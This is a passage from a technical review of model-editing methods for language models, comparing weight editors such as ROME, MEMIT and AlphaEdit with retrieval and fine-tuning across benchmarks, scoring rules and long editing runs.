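The other eight methods gave similar results. On CounterFact, they produced the target in 67 to 77% of cases when only the test prompt was negated, and in 76 to 86% when only the edit was negated.

Liu and colleagues explain this as a shortcut. They compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. An editing method likewise searches for a small change to the model that produces the target word. The method is given no examples where that word would be wrong, so it may only link the name to the word.

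This explanation is plausible because "not" comes after the subject. A token's representation cannot depend on later tokens, so the key at the end of "Danielle Darrieux" is the same with or without the "not", and the edited matrix returns the same value. Only later steps in the computation can differ between the two prompts.

Liu and colleagues give no scores for unedited models on the negated prompts, so some of the errors may come from a model that already handled "not" badly rather than from the edit. The negated edits on CounterFact are better evidence, because an unedited model rarely prefers the false target. After an edit such as "is not English", the model answered "English" in most cases. On zsRE the targets are true, so the model may have given some of them without the edit.

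Wiki-Counterfact is an exception to the paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset. When only the test prompt was negated, the nine methods produced the target in 4 to 8% of cases on Llama-3 and 2 to 15% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Edited models can therefore respond to "not" in some settings. The paper does not explain this result.

The two-answer comparison would have hidden much of the difference. Under it, MEMIT's CounterFact scores on Llama-3 were 99.6% for the plain prompt and 91.4% for the negated one, a gap of 8 points instead of 29.

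In a second test, the edited model had to judge a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama-3 called the new facts true in 64.6% of cases and Qwen2.5 in 37.3%, although both had edit success above 93%. These figures are probably somewhat too low, because Liu and colleagues excluded facts that the model called true both before and after the edit, but counted as errors those it called true before and false after.

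### Asking for an article

A longer text gives an edited model more chances to contradict itself. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues had models write two articles after each edit. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one article was about the tower and the other about the Champ de Mars, the park where it stands. Automatic raters, trained on ratings by GPT-4 and by people, scored the articles from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether the text reflected the edit, kept other facts intact and avoided contradictions.

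These ratings correlated weakly, if at all, with the usual short-answer scores. The correlations were 0.10 to 0.17 for how well an article reflected the edit, and −0.08 to 0.05 for how well it preserved other facts and avoided contradictions.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME raised the average rating for reflecting the edit from 2.2 to 5.4 but lowered the rating for preserving other facts about the subject from 3.5 to 1.9. MEND barely changed the preservation rating, at 3.4, but raised the rating for reflecting the edit to only 3.1.

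The articles contained errors that a test of the first few words would miss. One said that Nintendo created the iPod, then said in the next sentence that Apple did. After a MEMIT edit changed Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, the model described a different person with the same name, a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s.

Random errors in the ratings could explain part of the low correlation, because they push correlations towards zero. Even the human raters agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.348, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The rating for preserved facts can also penalise a model for a correct inference, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's country after an edit moves the tower to Rome. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they leave batch and sequential editing to later work.

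### Locality without a reference answer

Researchers have questioned locality scores for several years. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues proposed an improved benchmark in *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (2023). In their 2026 study of edit locality, Liu and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the negation tests, object to using reference answers at all.

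Locality scores can mislead because the reference answer may differ from what the model said before the edit. In one study, an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the reference on 51% of CounterFact locality prompts and 33% of zsRE ones. Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even when the unedited model agreed with the zsRE reference, its output matched it exactly in only 0.5% of cases.

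The two-answer comparison has the opposite fault. The unedited model passed it on 81.2% of the CounterFact prompts where the model disagreed with the reference, because it only had to prefer the reference to one alternative.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with itself. For an unrelated question q, let P be the original model's probabilities for the next token and P* the edited model's. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all tokens t:

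D(P‖P*) = Σₜ P(t | q) log [P(t | q) / P*(t | q)]

It is zero if the edit changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. A simpler measure is the share of the k most probable tokens before the edit that are still among the k most probable after it. If four of the top five are the same, the overlap is 80%.

To compare the measures, they wrote 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one MEMIT batch and varied λ, the weight on preserving existing outputs. A lower λ should do more damage. Top-1 overlap is the share of questions where the most probable next token stayed the same. The usual locality score is the two-answer comparison for CounterFact and token accuracy under teacher forcing for zsRE.

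| λ | CounterFact, usual locality | CounterFact, top-1 overlap | zsRE, usual locality | zsRE, top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

At the usual setting, the zsRE edits changed the most probable next token for more than half of the unrelated questions, yet the locality score went up. The answer can stay the same even when the first token changes. The edits train the model to reply with a bare name or date, so it may now start with the answer instead of an introductory phrase. Exact matches with the reference rose from 0.2% to 5.2% in the same test, which fits this explanation. The overlap measure therefore detects changes in behaviour, including harmless ones.

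The usual two-answer locality score was more sensitive on other models, so the criticism that it hardly changes applies mainly to Llama-3. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score on CounterFact fell steadily from 85.8% to 68.5% as λ decreased.

The choice of measure also affects comparisons between editors. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit and MEMIT had almost the same two-answer locality, at 87.2% and 87.7%. But AlphaEdit had a lower top-1 overlap (71.2% against 76.8%) and a higher divergence (0.63 against 0.43), so its projection did not protect unrelated answers better than MEMIT did in this single-batch test.

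Liu and colleagues also ranked ten editors on each dataset and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The τ was 0.97 for top-1 overlap and −0.09 for the usual locality scores. The rankings based on the usual scores may disagree partly because those scores are calculated differently on each dataset.

### Rankings that depend on the rule

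Edit success rankings can change even on a single dataset. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, by Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, compares MEMIT and LoRA with two methods that don't change the model's weights. One puts all the new facts in the prompt, and the other retrieves the four facts closest to the question. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact, in percent, with batches of 16 edits.

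| Scoring rule | MEMIT | LoRA | All facts in prompt | Retrieved facts | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer comparison | 86.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 61.4 |
| Teacher forcing | 31.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| Answer appears in 20 generated tokens | 46.2 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 20.0 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four editors under the two-answer comparison, last under teacher forcing and third when the model writes freely. According to the paper's text, MEMIT is last in free generation too, but in the paper's figures LoRA scores slightly lower there. The unedited model's 61.4% probably comes from the neighbourhood prompts, for which the old answer is still correct.

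On RippleEdits, a dataset that tests the consequences of an edit, the evaluation rule determines whether editing appears to help. The unedited GPT-J had the lowest accuracy under teacher forcing (35.3%) but the highest in free generation (54.3%). Some RippleEdits questions check for forgetting, and the unedited model answers all of those correctly by design.

Batch size also changes how the methods rank. With small batches, both prompt-based methods beat MEMIT on MQuAKE and RippleEdits, but MEMIT lost less accuracy as the batches grew. Putting all the facts in the prompt stopped working well on zsRE and CounterFact beyond 64 edits, because the facts no longer fitted in the model's input. LoRA, which Pohl and colleagues had tuned for batches of 16, usually did worse with larger ones.

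Searching the generated text for the answer introduces a further bias. On GPT-J, the retrieval method's score improved relative to the simpler prompt method's when the models wrote more text, and a manual check suggested that the improvement came from false matches. The search can also give the right result by accident. When asked for the main mineral in lithium batteries, one model began its answer with "Lithium". This didn't match because of the capital letter, and the response was counted as correct only because "lithium salts" appeared later.

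Of the 200 examples that people checked, 150 came from cases where at least one editor produced its first match in the second half of a 64-token response. The check therefore shows how false matches arise but does not measure how common they are overall.

### How a model that ignores the prompt would score

As described earlier, a model that ignores its prompt usually gets CounterFact scores near 50%, with edit success and locality adding up to 100%. If it prefers the new answer in a fraction q of the records, edit success and generalization are both q, and locality is 1 − q. The summary Score, the harmonic mean of the three measures, is then 3q(1 − q)/(2 − q). This peaks at about 51.5%, when q is 0.586, so such a model always scores below the collapse threshold of 60 in *Norm Anchors*.

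After the full CounterFact run in that study, Llama-3-8B edited with MEMIT scored 50.95% on generalization and 49.05% on locality. A model that ignores its prompts would get the same scores with q = 0.5095. The study did not directly test whether the edited model ignored its prompts, so that conclusion is an inference from the scores.

The sum alone would be weak evidence, because the unedited Llama-3-8B's scores of 9.39% and 89.79% also add up to 99.18%. That model usually gives a higher probability to the true answer, both for the edited subjects and for their neighbours. The inference is stronger because the edited model scored the same on the original prompts and the rewordings, and its generation entropy fell from 569 to 244, which means its writing had become very repetitive. MEMIT's scores were also near zero in the separate zsRE run.

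The same arithmetic can be used to check other editors. Adding generalization and locality and subtracting 100 shows how much more often the model prefers the new answer for edited subjects than for their neighbours. An ideal edit would score 100 points, and a model whose output doesn't depend on the prompt would score zero. The table lists these scores for the Llama-3-8B results.

| Editor | New answer preferred, reworded edit prompts (%) | New answer preferred, neighbourhood prompts (%) | Difference in points |
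|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.4 | 10.2 | −0.8 |
| MEMIT | 51.0 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| PRUNE | 49.9 | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| UltraEdit | 52.9 | 56.1 | −3.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.8 | 50.0 | 8.7 |
| AlphaEdit with norm anchoring | 82.7 | 39.6 | 43.2 |

UltraEdit's difference is slightly negative, so on this measure its edits affected neighbouring subjects at least as much as the intended ones. The model edited with UltraEdit still produced varied text, and the unedited model also scores near zero, so a difference near zero does not by itself mean the model is broken.

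Broken models score near 50% only if the new and old answers are equally likely to get the higher probability. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) reports a more extreme case from applying ROME in repeated rounds. After the fourth round, the new answer had a higher probability than the old one for every fact tested, giving a success rate of 100%. After the fifth, the success rate was 0%. Accuracy, which is stricter than the two-answer comparison, was 0% both times. Perplexity rose from 55 before editing to about 6,000 after the fourth round and 18,500 after the fifth, so the model was already badly damaged when its success rate was 100%.

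### What a successful edit says about location

Researchers also use edit success as evidence of where a model stores a fact. They identify a likely place, edit it and check whether the answer changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) call this reasonable but incomplete in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. A successful edit doesn't show that editing that place was necessary to change the answer, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the evidence for localization is stronger.

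An edit's success is weak evidence that it changed the stored fact. For any layer and any non-zero key k, ROME's formula can produce a matrix that returns exactly the target v′, and the editor chooses v′ by searching for an output that makes the new answer probable. The original fact could still be stored in another layer, with the edit merely overriding it. The negation results add to the doubt, because an edit that links a name to a word regardless of the sentence between them may not have changed the stored fact.

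Causal tracing provides separate evidence because it measures the effect of restoring internal vectors, without changing any weights. But it shows where information about the answer passes through the model, which may not be where the weights store it. To test whether localization helps with editing, researchers would have to edit the same facts in many layers and compare edit success in each layer with the strength of the tracing signal there.

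## Editing under realistic use, compared with retrieval and fine-tuning

Most experiments on weight editing compare one editor with another. Other ways to keep a model's answers current include training it further and storing new facts as text, then adding the relevant ones to each prompt. Several studies compare weight editing with these alternatives, or test it on questions closer to ordinary use than those in CounterFact.

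### Weight editors against stored text

Besides developing their theory of weak directions, Ren and colleagues compared a wide range of editing methods. They let the edited models answer freely, in up to 50 tokens, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge whether each answer meant the same as the target. The judge agreed with human ratings in 96% of 250 cases. Their version of zsRE uses false targets, which unedited models rarely produce.

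The comparison includes Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a retrieval method that three of the same researchers had developed. SCR stores each new fact as text. For each question, it finds the closest entries, filters them and puts them in the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

The table gives percentage scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the researchers edited in every zsRE fact, one at a time. The size of the steps between scores suggests that there were about 1,300 facts. Portability here covers questions such as those about the reverse of an edited relation.

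| Method | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

AlphaEdit was the only weight editor that kept most of its edits, but the model could rarely reason from them, so SCR's largest advantage is in portability. GRACE recalled most facts when the question used the same wording as the edit, but almost none when the wording changed.

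Locality measured against zsRE's reference answers is low even before editing, as it is in other tests that use those answers. A separate check compared each output with the unedited model's. After the full run, AlphaEdit left only 1.3% of the outputs for unrelated questions unchanged, while SCR left 46.0% unchanged and GRACE left all of them unchanged. Retrieval, which SCR uses, can therefore change unrelated answers too, because the text it adds to the prompt affects what the model writes.

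### Run length and settings

Ren and colleagues also tested shorter runs on the same model. For runs of 10 edits, for example, they divided 100 facts into ten groups, edited a fresh copy of it with each group and averaged the results. The table shows edit success in percent.

| Editor | 1 edit | 10 edits | 50 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
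| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 75 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Even single edits fell well short of the near-perfect scores in earlier papers. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit differed mainly in how long they lasted.

AlphaEdit's result depends heavily on λ, the constant that penalises large weight changes. In a separate test with λ at 1, edit success on zsRE was 86.6% for single edits but 37.2% after the full run. With λ at 10, it was 65.0% for single edits and 66.7% after the full run. A setting chosen for single edits can therefore work poorly in long runs. On Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored at or near zero after the full run with either setting.

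Results also depend on the dataset. On WikiData-Counterfact, a set of false statements about popular subjects, AlphaEdit's edit success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 30.5% in the main comparison, while SCR's was 88.2%.

### A model that reasons before it answers

Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and allowed it 1,024 tokens per response. After sequential zsRE edits, edit success was 90% for SCR, 46% for AlphaEdit, 38% for GRACE, and at most 2% for every other method.

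These scores are whole percentages, which suggests a run of only 100 facts. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's edit success was still 83% or 84% at 50 and 200 edits, so the reasoning model did much worse at a similar run length. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models store knowledge in a more distributed way. Judging from their sample outputs, long reasoning may simply give the model more chances to abandon the edited answer.

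One edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, whose father in Greek myth is Oedipus. The model's reasoning started with "Dagobert?" but then moved away from that name and ended with Clovis I, a Frankish king. Another edit named Darius III as the spouse of Atreus. The model's output began with this false claim, then rejected it as unsupported by any historical record. A test that scored only the first few words would have counted both edits as successful.

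The same editors had very different effects on the model's mathematics. The model's average on five benchmarks was 53.5% before editing. With ROME, it was 50.7% after 10 edits and zero after 100, while with AlphaEdit it was still 53.1% after 100. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 28.8% to 24.8% with AlphaEdit, a difference of eight questions out of 198 that could be chance.

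These results qualify Ren and colleagues' broader conclusion that weight editing consistently damages core abilities. Making 100 edits with AlphaEdit did little measurable harm to the model's mathematical ability, although the model failed to use many of the new facts.

RECT's average on the mathematics benchmarks fell to 45.1% after 10 edits, but that figure may be wrong. RECT has the same score, 33.02%, on both AMC and AIME 2024. The unedited model scored 68.67% on AMC, so a copying error could account for most of the apparent loss.

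### Events instead of single facts

News usually changes several facts at once. To test editing on such changes, Ren and colleagues used ELKEN, a dataset of events with questions about their consequences. They kept the factual questions and dropped those about future trends.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the unedited model answered 7.1% of these questions correctly. AlphaEdit raised the figure to 14.6% when the researchers edited each event into a fresh model, and to 14.2% after a sequential run. SCR raised it to 43.6% with single edits and 53.0% after the sequential run. Over the sequential run, AlphaEdit reduced locality from 56.7% to 20.0%, while SCR reduced it to 50.9%.

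However, SCR stored the full description of each event, while the weight editors received only short subject–relation–object statements that GPT-4o had extracted from it. In the researchers' example for GPT-4o, Paul Wight founds NexGen Technologies in Bergen and appoints Martin Allen as its chief executive. The extracted statements name the company and the executive but leave out Bergen. A weight editor cannot insert a detail that the extraction left out, so this step may account for part of SCR's lead.

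### Half a million changes from Wikidata

Even the full runs in these tests are short compared with how fast public knowledge changes. For *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit, the stream of Wikidata changes used in the *Norm Anchors* experiments. They compared successive snapshots from February to July 2024, extracted new and altered statements, and had a language model turn them into 506,035 questions in eight time steps.

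Each update also has a reworded question and one in the voice of a character, such as a pirate or a detective. Locality questions cover similar facts that should stay the same. For some updates, a two-step question combines two changed facts. For example, if the podcast is named after the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, the model has to name the maker of the device the podcast is named after.

ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates on Llama-2-7B. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's level within 10,000 updates.

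Thede and colleagues ran the full stream with two kinds of alternative. Their retrieval method stores every question with its answer and adds the two closest pairs to the prompt. Their training method, LoRA, makes ten passes over each time step's facts. In one version of LoRA, the researchers merge the weights after each step:

W_merged = 0.75 W_before + 0.25 W_trained

This is the same as adding only a quarter of the weight change from that step. For example, if training raises a weight from 2 to 6, merging sets it to 3, and the next step starts from there.

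The table gives average accuracy in percent for Llama-3-8B, tested after each time step on that step's questions.

| Method | Updated facts | Reworded | In character | Two-step | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| Retrieval | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |

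Retrieval's 99.2% score measures little more than the ability to look up a stored question, because the test repeats the same wording. The reworded questions are more informative, and retrieval still leads on them by a wide margin.

Retrieval helps much less with two-step questions. The question leaves out the middle subject (the iPod in the example), so a search based on similar wording often misses one of the two facts needed. The search found both in only about 10% of cases. Even then, the models usually failed to combine them.

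Plain LoRA worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then declined until it did no better than the unedited model. LoRA with merging learned less at first but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates. The gain from merging is consistent with other evidence that smaller weight changes make long runs more stable.

The absolute accuracies are hard to interpret because Thede and colleagues describe 82% of the questions as unsolved, yet each unedited model scored between 41% and 50%. Both can be true if "unsolved" means that at least one of the five models failed. Otherwise, the accuracy score must include partial credit, as it does under teacher forcing. The rise in locality also shows that the updates changed answers they were not supposed to affect, even if the new answers matched the references more often.

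In this comparison, LoRA differs from ROME and MEMIT in training schedule as well as method. LoRA trains on tens of thousands of facts together, with ten passes over each, while ROME and MEMIT apply their edits sequentially. The collapse is also specific to older editors. ENCORE with anchored targets, for example, kept most of its edits over tens of thousands of facts from this dataset.

### Medical exam questions

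Chen and colleagues built a smaller but more demanding test, MedEditBench, from two sets of medical exam questions. They edited the model with the correct answers to questions it had got wrong, then asked it to apply the new knowledge to clinical cases. They measured how much it retained using separate questions that it had answered correctly before the edits. They left out retrieval because they wanted to know what a model learns in its weights.

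The table gives accuracy in percent on one of the two sets, MedMCQA, after single edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Edited questions | New clinical cases | Retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.6 | 70.8 |
| ROME | 32.7 | 29.6 | 61.6 |
| MEMIT | 28.3 | 25.2 | 64.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 31.2 | 86.7 |
| GRACE | 36.0 | 29.2 | 80.7 |

Across three models and both question sets, nearly all methods scored below 50% on the edited questions. The best result was 66.0%, from LoRA with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

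The starting values of 0 and 100 come from how Chen and colleagues selected the questions. Any change that made the model's answers more random would raise the first two scores and lower the third. If the test questions still have four options, guessing would score about 25%, so MEMIT's 25.2% on clinical cases may reflect no learning.

The other set, MedExQA, is also very small. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores on it are all multiples of 1/46, which implies 46 questions and a standard error of about 7 points. The evidence that editing is weak overall is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the methods.

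Chen and colleagues argue that a bare answer gives the model too little to learn from. They instead have the model read a reference text and explain why the answer is correct, then use that explanation as the target of the edit. This improved performance by up to 11.3%. A user who already has the reference text could also put it in the prompt, so a comparison with retrieval would have been useful here too.

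### The case for fine-tuning

The strong results for LoRA are surprising because editing papers usually present fine-tuning as a weak baseline. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) was an early challenge to that view. With two small changes to the training procedure, ordinary fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors at inserting many facts together and did respectably on single edits.

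*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* attributes fine-tuning's poor reputation in model editing to depth-first training, which finishes each fact before starting the next. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first: it makes repeated passes over all the data in small batches. Returning to this schedule accounts for a large part of the improvement over earlier fine-tuning. The paper also argues that earlier studies trained the wrong weights because they copied the choice of weights from other editing methods. Its method, LocFT-BF, combines the breadth-first schedule with a better choice of weights.

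The 2 × 2 example uses ROME's simplest formula in place of gradient descent to show why repeated passes help. After one pass through the two edits, the matrix returns the exact value for the second fact, but it returns (2, 4) instead of (2, 6) for the first.

Repeating the first edit changes the second row of the matrix to (1.8, 2.4), and repeating the second changes it to (1, 2.4). The first fact now returns (2, 4.4). Each further pass closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the second value returned for the first fact is 4.72 after the next pass and about 5.8 after ten repeats in all. The matrix approaches the batch solution, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 4), but a depth-first editor stops after the first pass.

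This argument applies when all the facts are available together. For facts that arrive one by one, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* offers a compromise called GLIME. At each step, it minimises

L = L_edit + L_pref + λL_replay

L_edit is the usual loss for the new fact, and L_replay is the same loss for a few stored earlier facts, weighted by λ. L_pref uses pairs of better and worse responses to unrelated prompts. It penalises the model for giving the worse response a higher probability than the better one, which is meant to preserve the general quality of the model's writing.

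GLIME also removes the part of each gradient G that would interfere with earlier edits:

G′ = G(I − BBᵀ)

The columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors along the input directions that earlier updates used. Suppose B has the single column (1, 0), and G has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Then G′ has rows (0, 2) and (0, 4), so this update does not change the output for the key (1, 0).

The table compares two editors, GLIME and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each inserted facts one by one, either 743 from zsRE or about 3,000 from a corrected version of MQuAKE. Scores are edit success in percent.

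| Editor | zsRE, teacher forcing | zsRE, free generation | MQuAKE, teacher forcing | MQuAKE, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 88.2 | 53.8 | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| GLIME | 91.5 | 67.0 | 93.7 | 83.0 |

The two editors score about 3 points apart on both datasets under teacher forcing, but in free generation GLIME leads by 13 points on zsRE and 23 on MQuAKE. A plain fine-tuning method in the same experiment scored only 10.6% and 3.5% in free generation, so the training procedure matters at least as much as the choice to fine-tune.

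GLIME still disturbs other answers. In free generation on zsRE, its locality was 13.3%, below AlphaEdit's 18.7%. The study did not include a method that retrieves facts as text, so it cannot show whether better training would close the gap with SCR.

### Whether retrieval is a fair rival

Retrieval avoids the hardest part of the task because it stores nothing in the weights. Ren and colleagues accept this and describe SCR as a reference point rather than a direct competitor. The comparison is still fair for a user who only wants correct answers, as long as it includes the resources used at run time.

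In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an AlphaEdit edit took 14.07 seconds, while adding a fact to SCR's store took almost no time. With 1,000 stored facts, SCR took 1.75 seconds to answer a question and the edited model took 0.83. At 0.92 seconds saved per question, AlphaEdit makes up the time for one edit after about 15 questions. For 1,000 edits, that is roughly 15,000 questions, which a busy service would soon pass. However, AlphaEdit was less accurate at that point, with an edit success of 74.0% compared with 84.8% for SCR.

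Retrieval caused a similar delay in WikiBigEdit, roughly doubling the time for each question. For applications that cannot tolerate this, the relevant alternative to weight editing is continued training, which adds almost no delay. Thede and colleagues found that continued training, like retrieval, outperformed the weight editors they tested.

Retrieval also gets worse as the store grows. SCR's edit success fell from 97.0% with 10 facts to 84.4% with the full zsRE set. In WikiBigEdit, accuracy on reworded versions of older facts declined as newer entries filled the store.

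Both studies also made retrieval easy by storing one short, relevant entry for each tested fact. Real document collections can contain outdated and misleading texts, and in Anand's stress test with such texts even the unedited model got many questions wrong.

Combining editing with retrieval does not solve the problem. When Ren and colleagues added SCR's retrieval to a model with all the AlphaEdit edits, edit success was 81.9% and portability was 26.8%. The unedited model with the same retrieval scored 84.4% and 46.4%. The edits had evidently made the model worse at reasoning from text in its prompt. With ROME, the combination already scored zero after 100 edits, because the model was too damaged to use even a correct document.

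Weight editing still has a clear advantage over retrieval when the model has to work without an external store. For instance, someone who publishes a model's weights cannot ensure that others will run the model with the retrieval system, and without that system the model gives its old answers. For such cases, a fair test would compare weight editors with well-run fine-tuning under the same limits on data, computing time and damage to other abilities.
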